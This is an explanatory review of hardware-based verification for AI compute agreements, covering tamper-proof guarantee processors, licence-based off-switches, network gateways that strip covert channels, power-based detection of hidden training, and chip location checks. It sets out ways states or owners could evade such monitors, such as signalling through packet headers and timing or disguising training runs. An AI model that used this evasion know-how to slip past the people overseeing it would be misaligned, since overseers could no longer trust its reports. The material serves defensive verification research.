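A dishonest owner might feed the guarantee processor false readings. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne propose an *interlock*, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. The interlock encrypts whatever leaves, and the guarantee processor decides which other devices receive the key. The verifier then doesn't have to trust the AI chip or know how it works.

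The interlock has to process data as fast as it arrives, and that speed depends on where the interlock sits. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 with neighbouring chips, and 128 over the slower link that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing equal to about 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's capacity respectively. An interlock at the edge of the network is therefore much easier to build, but less of the chip's data passes through it.

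The enclosure has to stop the owner from cutting into the device. One design embeds a conductive mesh in the walls and constantly measures its electrical properties, which change if a drill breaks the mesh. If the device detects such a change, it wipes its keys so it can no longer sign statements. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by permanently altering thousands of tiny switches called antifuses. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power.

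Small cryptographic processors already come in enclosures like this, but AI chips are harder to enclose because they run hot and often need repair. One Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected stops. If nobody may open the enclosure, the operator has to build in spare chips. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states could probably break into the best enclosures on sale, although nobody had published a successful attack on the four products with the highest security rating.

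The parties also need a way to change the rules. An ordinary device accepts an update if its manufacturer has signed it. A FlexHEG device could instead require signatures from at least *k* of *n* named parties, such as four out of five governments. It would check each signature against a stored list and count each party only once. Adjusting a threshold within an agreed range might take fewer signatures than adopting a new set of rules.

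### Counting operations across a cluster

The simplest use for such hardware is *on-chip metering*. A counter records operations, clock cycles or data transfers, and a secure part of the chip signs the total. O'Gara and colleagues note that modern AI chips already track many of these quantities, though a verifier would have to protect the counters from the chip's owner.

The total for one chip doesn't show how much compute went into a model, because thousands of chips may have contributed. Petrie and Aarne would attach the count to the data:

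1. Each chip starts with an empty memory, a new ID and a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data, its interlock attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with each chip's count.
3. The receiving interlock merges this log with its own. If a chip appears in both, it keeps the higher count.
4. When a finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock signs the log, and anyone can add up the counts.

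Listing each chip's operations separately in the log avoids counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take only about 30 megabytes.

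A prover could try to disguise one long run as several short ones by saving a half-trained model and later loading it as if it were data. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that an auditor approve large files from outside, or that the files be held for a set time. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP and the wait is three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP takes ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus the computing time. Honest developers would face the same delay with new data unless an auditor approved it.

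Establishing what kind of work the chips are doing is much harder. Petrie and Aarne's preferred method is for the developer's software to declare each operation as it happens. The guarantee processors would check a sample and assemble the declarations into a *compute graph*, which records the operations that produced each piece of data. Other software would then examine the graph for signs of, say, reinforcement learning. At 10 kilobytes a second per chip, 100,000 chips would add a gigabyte to the graph every second, so the devices would have to share the analysis. Petrie and Aarne say this method needs significant research. The claim that FlexHEG could check almost any property is unproven, because it depends on software that doesn't exist yet.

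### From new firmware to custom silicon

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions.

| Option | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the server's ordinary processors, backed by existing TEEs | Quickest to deploy | The owner can run other software instead |
| Firmware | Low-level code on chips already in use | Needs no new parts and could require licences | Needs the manufacturer's help, and physical attacks can bypass it |
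| Retrofit | An added or replaced part, such as a network card, plus an enclosure | Works with existing chips from several makers | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| Custom silicon | The AI chip itself or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Takes longest |

A typical attack on firmware disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks a signature, so that the chip accepts unapproved code.

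Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might use them for many years. Custom silicon was unlikely to meet that date. They estimated that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would still matter for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the transition would have finished between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. If they started in December 2026, it would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

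Firmware or retrofitted parts could be ready in two to four years if they proved easy to integrate, so 2027 was the optimistic end. Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outsiders to modify. It already handles the traffic between servers and often encrypts it. Amazon fits its own network cards to servers with NVIDIA chips, so the AI chip's maker doesn't have to supply this part.

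They also consider putting the checks in the AI chip's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds the model weights in stacked layers of silicon packaged next to the main processor. A guarantee processor in this memory *chiplet* (a small piece of silicon that shares a package with others) could read the weights directly, take the random snapshots that Shavit proposed, and recheck some of the calculations. All leading AI chips need HBM, few companies can make it, and one design might work with several brands of AI chip.

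In 2025 HBM had little or no programmable computing power, but memory makers are adding some. The hardware site ServeTheHome describes a custom version from Samsung whose bottom layer can take over some of the main processor's functions. Samsung is doing this because conventional ways to improve chips are reaching physical limits, not for verification. The change could still make room for a guarantee processor.

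### Checking which chips are connected

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange data constantly, so a rule could limit how many chips may connect. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a *fixed set*, the chips in a group exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. With an *adjustable cap*, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips before exchanging data with them and stops accepting new connections when it reaches a limit set by the regulator. Encryption could support both versions, because a chip without the right key can't read the data.

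Fixed sets make repairs awkward, since a replacement chip doesn't belong to the set. More seriously, a prover might need to compromise only a few chips. In a common form of training, groups of chips process different data and then share their averaged gradients. A few compromised chips could carry these averages between groups that are supposed to be separate. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, which makes limits on fast connections less effective. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a feasibility survey, nobody yet makes chips with built-in networking limits.

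### Licences and off-switches

A *licence* here is a digital file that allows a chip to do a fixed amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it shuts down or slows down until the owner gets another licence. The think tank RAND has described a version that would cut the chip's performance to 1% of normal.

Suppose a licence covers 10^21 operations, and a chip that can do 10^15 operations a second is 40% busy on average. The licence lasts

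10^21 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would use up 100,000 of these licences, so a regulator could limit large runs by limiting how many it issued. With 10,000 chips, each chip would use ten licences and the run would take about 290 days.

The regulator also has to decide what to count. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument for counting clock cycles, which are easy to track and hard to falsify. But the clock runs even when the chip is mostly idle, so a licence for the number of cycles the chip needs to do 10^21 operations at full speed would run out in under 12 days, however little the chip was used.

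To prevent forgery, the regulator signs each licence and the chip checks the signature. Each licence names one chip, so the owner can't use it on other chips. It also has a higher serial number than the previous licence, so the owner can't use it twice.

An attacker who defeats a single licence check frees the whole chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would instead scatter thousands of tiny locks across it. Each lock controls a small but essential circuit, such as one that adds numbers or routes data, and works like this:

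1. When the chip powers on, the lock's allowance is zero and its circuit doesn't work.
2. The lock generates a random number, which the owner sends to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The lock checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the circuit stops.

Old licences can't be reused, because the lock generates a new random number each time. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging adjacent circuits. The main design also stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to steal. Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use at most 400 million of the 80 billion on an H100, or 0.5%. The authority's signing keys would become a more attractive target, since anyone who stole them could license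 every chip. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together.

A chip could also slow down by degrees. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an A100 chip with restrictions on its cache, a small store of fast memory. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its size slowed the calculations for reading a prompt by up to 80%, but barely affected those for writing an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the calculations for writing an answer instead. A regulator might therefore be able to slow one kind of work without stopping everything else on the chip.

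### What exists in late 2026

Some of the components are already on sale. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain processor features. PUFsecurity (2026), a chip-security company, reports that server-management chips from ASPEED include Caliptra, an open-source security design that Petrie and colleagues suggest extending into a guarantee processor. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a preview of a system from OPAQUE that decrypts a model only on approved machines. OPAQUE tried it on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, but the system relies on existing TEEs and so shares their vulnerability to physical attack.

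AMD has announced chips with built-in protection against tampering, though it says they are not tamper-proof. As TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* explains, a second layer of silicon covers the back of the main one and detects attacks. If someone removes this second layer, the chip will not start. The design is close to a FlexHEG enclosure on the scale of a single chip, but AMD is aiming it at uses such as defence systems and industrial equipment, not large-scale AI training. AMD expects to have samples in the second half of 2027.

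The more ambitious devices are at an earlier stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail, but their complete device, with its interlock, enclosure and automatic checks, was still a design. Petrie's off-switch is also a design, and Ma and colleagues have tested their throttles only in simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical.

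Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry could turn into products. Chip buyers could also create demand, but they would have to act early. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for protecting AI systems from hostile states, notes that tamper protection and encrypted links must be in the design before a chip goes into production.

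### Reporting or enforcing

A device that can stop a chip is harder to secure than one that only reports on it. A state that breaks into a reporting device wants to keep the break-in secret, so an enclosure that shows damage an inspector would notice may be enough. If the state attacks the device openly, everyone knows it has left the agreement.

A state could gain a lot by openly attacking a device that enforces rules. Petrie and Aarne expect that the state might assign thousands of experts to find a flaw, and a single software flaw could unlock all its chips. The enclosure would have to disable the chip before the attackers got through, which makes false alarms expensive. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every hundred years, an operator with 100,000 of them would lose nearly three chips a day.

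Enforcement is also harder to agree on than reporting. A government that accepts reporting devices can still run whatever it likes and face the consequences, but enforcement could let other governments stop its work. Updates would also have to be compulsory, because an owner could otherwise avoid a new rule by not installing the update that contains it.

Proponents reply that enforcement is optional. Petrie and colleagues say that a device that only reports gives states no coercive power they didn't already have, and the parties could add binding rules later if enough of them signed. They could also agree on a minimum set of permitted uses that no update could remove, although nobody could then fix a security flaw in that part without the owners' cooperation. Petrie and Aarne also argue that the device doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it isn't worthwhile for most cheats.

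For states that can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each rival bloc supply its own guarantee processor. A device would lock if its two processors disagreed. This would stop either bloc from secretly approving forbidden work, but it could also let one bloc shut down the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

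The reply is convincing for devices that only report, but less so for enforcement between major powers. Petrie and colleagues concede that a state with its own chip factories could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the device. Their simple model of a treaty also suggests that reporting alone could keep major powers in it if the others detected cheating early enough to hold the cheat's chance of winning an AI race to 75% or less. Participants would also have to believe that uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and not value victory too far above the existing balance of power. Enforcement would add more against groups that can't make their own chips and don't fear punishment. Petrie designed the off-switch mainly for such groups, and gives the example of a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock 10,000 or more chips.

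## Watching untrusted chips from outside

A sealed guarantee processor is useful only if both sides trust it, and rival states may never agree on a chip that neither could have tampered with. Cankaya's *A system overview* recommends that researchers largely stop looking for such a chip. It proposes treating every AI chip as untrusted and attaching simple devices to the cables of existing data centres. Each side would rely only on processors it trusts and would check everything the other side's processors send out.

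The main attraction is speed. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months of an agreement, using parts that companies already sell. It should cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Both sides would still have to inspect a few components, but these contain no digital logic. The most important is the *optical splitter*, which copies the light in one glass fibre into two. The simplest kind is two fibres fused together, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

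The verifier would record hashes of the data entering and leaving the building, without seeing what the chips compute. This assumes that a secret computation is of little use if its results can't get out.

### The gateway

Cankaya and colleagues propose a Secure Gateway Device. Every data cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through one, just behind the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. Data travels in *packets*, each with a *header* holding addresses and other delivery details, and a *payload* holding the content, such as part of an answer.

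Hashing the payloads would be enough if the prover had no other way to send a message. But the sender can choose many of the details in a header. When a data centre opens a connection, for example, it picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, so each choice could carry nearly 15 bits of secret data. The gaps between packets could also carry a message, as in Morse code. The gateway therefore cleans the traffic as well as recording it:

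1. The two sides produce random numbers in advance by a joint coin flip. Each side's device picks a string of bits and commits to it, then both reveal their strings. The result has a 1 wherever the two strings differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's string.
2. The gateway overwrites the free choices in each header with these numbers. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right customer.
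3. It holds the packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes any message in the gaps.
4. It hashes the payloads in groups and sends the hashes, and nothing else, along a separate fibre towards the verifier.
5. A splitter on that fibre gives the prover a copy. The prover has its own record of the traffic, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the verifier's equipment isn't sending out secrets.
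6. A device under the prover's control re-sends the hashes at regular times, in case the verifier's equipment is signalling through their timing. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device hasn't changed them.

A prover could still leak data by varying how many packets it sends in each interval, or the order in which it mixes packets from different connections, so Cankaya and colleagues would keep both fixed. It could also cut answers short and blame faulty hardware. At normal failure rates, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 such failures a day. Each could carry 13 bits, or roughly a kilobit a day in total. Far more could leak through the answers, because approximate recomputation leaves about 0.1 bit per token unexplained, or 40 Mbit/s for a cluster of that size. The gateway can therefore limit leaks tightly only if recomputation is exact.

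The prover also needs protection from a verifier who tries to guess what each hash covers. Guessing would be impractical if each hash covered at least ten tokens.

The prover has to store everything the gateway hashes. In a deliberately pessimistic estimate, 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second, and every token travels in its own 200-byte wrapper. That comes to 40 gigabytes a second, or 1.26 million terabytes a year. Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of the disks at under 1% of the data centre's, and more efficient formatting would greatly reduce it.

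### Following one record into the audit facility

Suppose the gateway hashes 150 packets at a time, with one token in each packet, and sends out a 120-token answer followed by a 70-token answer. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. Months later, the verifier picks that hash at random.

The check takes place in a sealed facility inside the prover's data centre, which might be as small as three racks of servers. Cankaya's *A system overview* describes what happens next:

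1. The verifier sends the hash into the facility through a one-way link.
2. The prover supplies both requests, both answers and the conditions under which it ran the model.
3. At least three separate computer systems receive identical copies. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
4. Each system rebuilds the 150 packets, hashes them and compares the result with the verifier's hash.
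5. Each reruns the requests and checks that it gets the same answers.
6. Each checks the work against the rules. It might look up whether the model is on an approved list, or use another AI model to judge whether a customer was doing something forbidden.
7. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases a result that both sides can see. If nothing is wrong, this can be as short as the hash that the verifier asked about.

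A prover that can't produce data matching the hash fails the check. If the data match but the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about its set-up, or something may have broken. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves the facility and the parties investigate. The verifier's system could leak information one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

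This facility needs tighter security than the rest of the data centre because it contains verifier-controlled equipment that handles the prover's weights and customer data. Even a few leaked bits could matter, but three racks are much easier to guard than a whole data centre. Harack and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, with simple recording devices in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for the private checks.

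Keeping the records also makes cheating riskier over time. The verifier can return to old hashes with better software, so a cheater has to evade checks that don't exist yet. If zero-knowledge proofs become efficient enough, Cankaya would use them instead of the facility.

### Looking for work that stays inside

The gateway controls what leaves the building, but the chips could still do undeclared work inside it. A prover might run a long secret calculation whose result is a single yes or no. The verifier therefore also needs to know whether the chips had spare capacity.

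Compute accounting gives an estimate. Take a data centre with 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second and are 40% busy on average. In 90 days they could do

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

If the declared work adds up to 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP, the prover has about a tenth left to explain, or 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is 31 times the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's proposed treaty.

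The amount of unexplained compute depends heavily on the chips' actual utilization. At 36% there is none, while at 45% there is 7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than double the earlier estimate. Exact recomputation can help estimate utilization because it confirms details that affect it, such as the batch size.

A power meter provides another estimate of how much work chips are doing, since busy chips use more electricity. But some operations need more energy than others, so the same reading can correspond to many different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a formula for the most hidden computing that a given power record allows. This limit may be loose. If the declared work could have needed anything from 45 to 50 megawatts and the meter reads 50, up to 5 megawatts might have gone into something else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying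 Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared work. The verifier can then measure how much power that work needs, which narrows the range.

#### Memory challenges

Hidden work also takes up memory. In a *memory challenge*, the verifier asks a machine for a piece of data it should be holding and times the reply. Like the surprise tests suggested for trusted execution environments, this can confirm that the declared model is present. It can also show that nothing else is there if the verifier first fills all the memory with random data, which the prover can't compress, and then asks for pieces at random.

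The timing matters because a prover that moved some of the random data elsewhere to make room for a hidden model would answer late. According to Cankaya's *A system overview*, a server can read its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds and reading from even a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3.

Filling the memory also erases its previous contents. A secret training run would lose its progress, because the prover couldn't have sent a copy of the weights out through the gateway. Cankaya estimates that filling the memory of a *pod*, a group of racks with a few hundred chips, would take tens of minutes. Filling the built-in drives too would take hours, and the machines can't do other work in the meantime.

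Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a device on the network can tell one server's memory from another's by timing, and regards memory challenges as an optional addition to the gateway. However, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports experiments in which timing and memory delays revealed patterns of chip use even when the verifier trusted neither the chip nor the server. These patterns are statistical signs of activity and don't identify the work being done.

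### Limiting the traffic between chips

If a rule bans large training runs but allows inference, the verifier may not need to read any traffic. It could instead limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. This would slow training much more than inference, because copies of a model must constantly share gradients when they train together but exchange little data when they serve customers.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compare the bandwidth needed for training and inference, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. One set of its gradients takes up about 1.34 terabytes. If each group of chips sends and receives one set every 10 seconds, it needs about 270 gigabytes a second. For inference, 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second, at two bytes per token, need only 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly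 200,000 times less. Under a limit of 1 megabyte a second, sending one uncompressed set of gradients would take more than two weeks.

Another test of the idea used two connected machines with two A100 chips each. Training sent about 1 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, still below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. DiLoCo, a training method that shares updates much less often, cut total traffic by a factor of about 100, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor detected.

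The method is cheap and reveals little about the prover's work, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge its weaknesses. Their monitor was software on the prover's own machines, so a dishonest prover could easily fake its reports. Loading a model onto the chips exceeds the limit, so honest provers would need an exception. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and may need much less traffic than ordinary training. A limit also can't distinguish one model's inference from another's, or prevent training that stays within one group of chips.

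Amodo, a British hardware company, has built a version that limits traffic with separate network processors. This moves the limit out of the prover's software, which addresses the first of these objections but not the others.

### Telling training from inference by power use

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power use. Unlike inference, training updates the model's weights at the end of each step. Moving data in and out of memory limits the speed of this update, so the power drops briefly.

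In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to detect training from the readings of sensors inside the chip, such as power and temperature. They built a classifier from more than 1,400 labelled recordings, which included 59 kinds of training disguised as something else. But the prover's software reads these sensors and could report false values.

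In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, and tested their program on models that were new to it. They then tried four ways to disguise training. These slowed the training by 28% to 69%, so even a successful disguise would delay the developer.

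Kimpson used the same kind of probe but trained the program to recognize only the declared work. It flags anything else, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how a prover might disguise training.

| Study | What it measures | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the chip | 98% accuracy, on nine types of chip | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra test for the weight update |
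| Kimpson | Current in the power cable | At least 99.9% of training recordings flagged | Not tested |

Kimpson's figure covers five kinds of disguise but excludes the kind that worked best against the other two programs. In continuous monitoring, the program also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

The detector gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was busy for only half an hour of that time, so the rate for a busy chip is uncertain. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 11,000 an hour in a data centre with 100,000 chips. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many at once, since a large training run would occupy thousands of chips. A correct alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. Work without an AI model, such as multiplying large tables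 of numbers, set off the detector just as training did.

This approach depends on an honest recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost continuously while the chip was idle, so the verifier would have noticed the mistake. But when the recording secretly included some training, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier watch the recording being made and later test the monitor with work that should set off the alarm.

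All these results come from small experiments. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and Gargiulo and Kulp also used a single chip. Nobody has shown that the patterns remain as clear when thousands of chips serve many models at once.

### Guarding the building

A gateway doesn't work if data can bypass it. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) considers how a prover might send data by radio, through power lines, or as sound in metal and water. It recommends metal enclosures, power-line filters, jammers, sensors, and unannounced inspections for hidden equipment. The parts would probably cost less than 1% of the price of the monitored cluster, not counting guards or any hardware that inspectors take apart.

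These defences don't have to be perfect. At 5 kilobits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years. But a short message could still leak quickly at that rate, so the defences are much better at stopping a stolen or secretly trained model from leaking than at stopping one valuable answer.

Training needs a larger guarded area than inference. For inference, a pod can hold a complete model, so most of its fast traffic stays inside and the verifier only has to watch the slower links that lead out. A large training run connects many pods, so the verifier would have to put the whole cluster behind the gateway or tap the fast cables inside it. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a tap between racks captures the traffic between them but misses traffic within a rack. Tapping each chip would capture that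 traffic too, but Baker and colleagues consider this very difficult because the links carry terabytes a second and some use proprietary designs.

Training across several sites is even harder. In the DeepSeek-R1 example, a site that sent one set of gradients every 10 seconds would produce 134 gigabytes a second, more than three times the pessimistic estimate for a data centre with 100,000 chips doing inference. The verifier also couldn't explain what one site sent without checking what it had received from the others.

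### What still has to be shown

Nobody has tested the full gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits. They have good reason to expect faster hardware to work, because stock exchanges already record their traffic with similar taps, and other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers and timing at full network speed. But nobody has tested the combination, especially against a state trying to defeat it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months, and want security specialists to attack it.

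Some of this work has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps with approximate recomputation on a rack of H200 chips. It also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

Cankaya's *A system overview* lists several other open problems. Data centres send out a lot of traffic unrelated to AI requests, such as maintenance data, and nobody knows how much of it a verifier could recompute. The parties would need a safe way to install and power the taps, and a way to raise an alarm that neither side could block. They would also have to agree on how to handle a mismatch, because a prover could blame it on a broken chip and a verifier could mistake a real fault for cheating.

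The plan covers only the data centres that the verifier knows about. Commenting on its forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026), a reader objected that the two sides would still need a trusted way to track chips, since a government could do secret work in a building it never declared. Cankaya agreed and left that problem to others.

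## Where the chips are

Recomputation, sealed enclosures and network taps work only on chips the verifier knows about, so the verifier also has to track those chips and search for unreported ones.

Most work on tracking chips comes from export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its officials want to know whether chips sold legally to, say, a company in Malaysia stay there. Avellar (2026) suggests in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that export control could also be a trial for the checks that a future international agreement on AI would need.

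### How chips go missing

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual route for smuggling restricted chips into China in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a third country imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China, after which the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) found that restricted chips also reach China through universities.

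According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), NVIDIA said in October that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. That may be true, but a verifier cares more about whether the missing chips are enough for a forbidden training run. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. At about $30,000 each, that is some 33,000 chips. If one owner had them all and ran each at 40% of a peak 10^15 FLOP per second, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 87 days.

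### Measuring distance by delay

The main technical proposal is to time how long a chip takes to answer a *landmark server*, a trusted computer in a known place:

1. The landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key, as it does for an attestation, and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and they have to cover the distance twice. A round trip of t seconds therefore means that the chip is at most

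d = 200,000 × t / 2

kilometres away. For 10 milliseconds this gives 1,000 km. The chip is usually much closer, because cables take detours and the equipment along the way adds delay. With several landmarks, the verifier can draw a circle around each one and conclude that the chip is somewhere in the area where the circles overlap.

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur. The nearest Chinese province, the island of Hainan, is nearly 1,900 km away, so if the chip replies to a local landmark within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in China. A smuggler could try a radio link, which carries signals at about 300,000 km per second, but even then the chip could be at most 1,500 km away. The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network equipment could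 easily add that much delay.

Someone cheating can slow a signal down but can't speed it up. A commentary in the Washington Examiner notes that extra delay only enlarges the area where the chip might be, which looks suspicious in itself. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals, by contrast, are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

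Because of the signature, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key or trick its software before another machine near the landmark could answer for the chip. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports tracking, concedes that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. The argument is good if the smuggler has to break into each chip separately, but the smuggler might be able to exploit the same software flaw on all of them.

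The method is cheap by the standards of this field, though estimates vary. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS report by Brass and Aarne, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, cited by Transformer, assumes 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A trial with H100 chips used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so the verifier may not need new ones.

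### What a reply leaves open

A chip can respond only if it has power and a connection to the landmark. Avellar points out that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers usually divert them. A chip also doesn't need an internet connection to train a model, so a smuggler can keep it offline. The verifier then knows at most where the chip was when it last responded.

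In practice, a missing reply is therefore the main warning sign. But honest owners also have broken chips, spare chips and chips on closed networks, so someone has to find out why a chip has not replied. Avellar compares site inspections, which give good evidence but take a lot of work, with video tours, which take less work but could be staged by the owner or faked with AI. Avellar suggests using signal delay for routine checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

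Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached much the same conclusion. They judged signal delay and physical inspections the two best methods. They found signal delay more cost-effective, and recommended adding a small number of inspections. Even a few inspections can be likely to detect missing chips. If a tenth of a site's chips are missing and an inspector asks to see 29, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that at least one of the 29 is missing is 1 − 0.9^29, or about 95%.

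Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another option, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. This doesn't reveal where they are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid raising an alarm.

A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. Some Chinese companies rent NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The chips never move, so they pass every location check. The US Commerce Department brought in rules on remote access in November 2026, but it will need evidence about customers and workloads to enforce them.

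### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced by Senator Tom Cotton on 8 May, would make chip tracking compulsory. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of a House version.

The requirements became looser over time. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) required each chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, asked instead for a mechanism that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. This June 2026 text allows four kinds:

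- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps secure control of them or from another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable
- signal-delay checks by a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that the department finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

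The "attestations" in the text are statements from a company rather than a chip, so the Commerce Department could accept compliance plans that involve no signal from the chip.

The department would have 270 days to propose rules and a year to complete them. It could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip. An international agreement would need a similar register, but this one would have large gaps because it would exclude chips inside the United States, chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres, and chips that China makes for itself. The department could also waive the requirements under certain conditions, including that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. CBO (2026), Congress's budget office, estimated that administering an earlier version of the bill would take ten extra staff and cost $12 million over 2026–2031.

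#### Whether tracking is feasible

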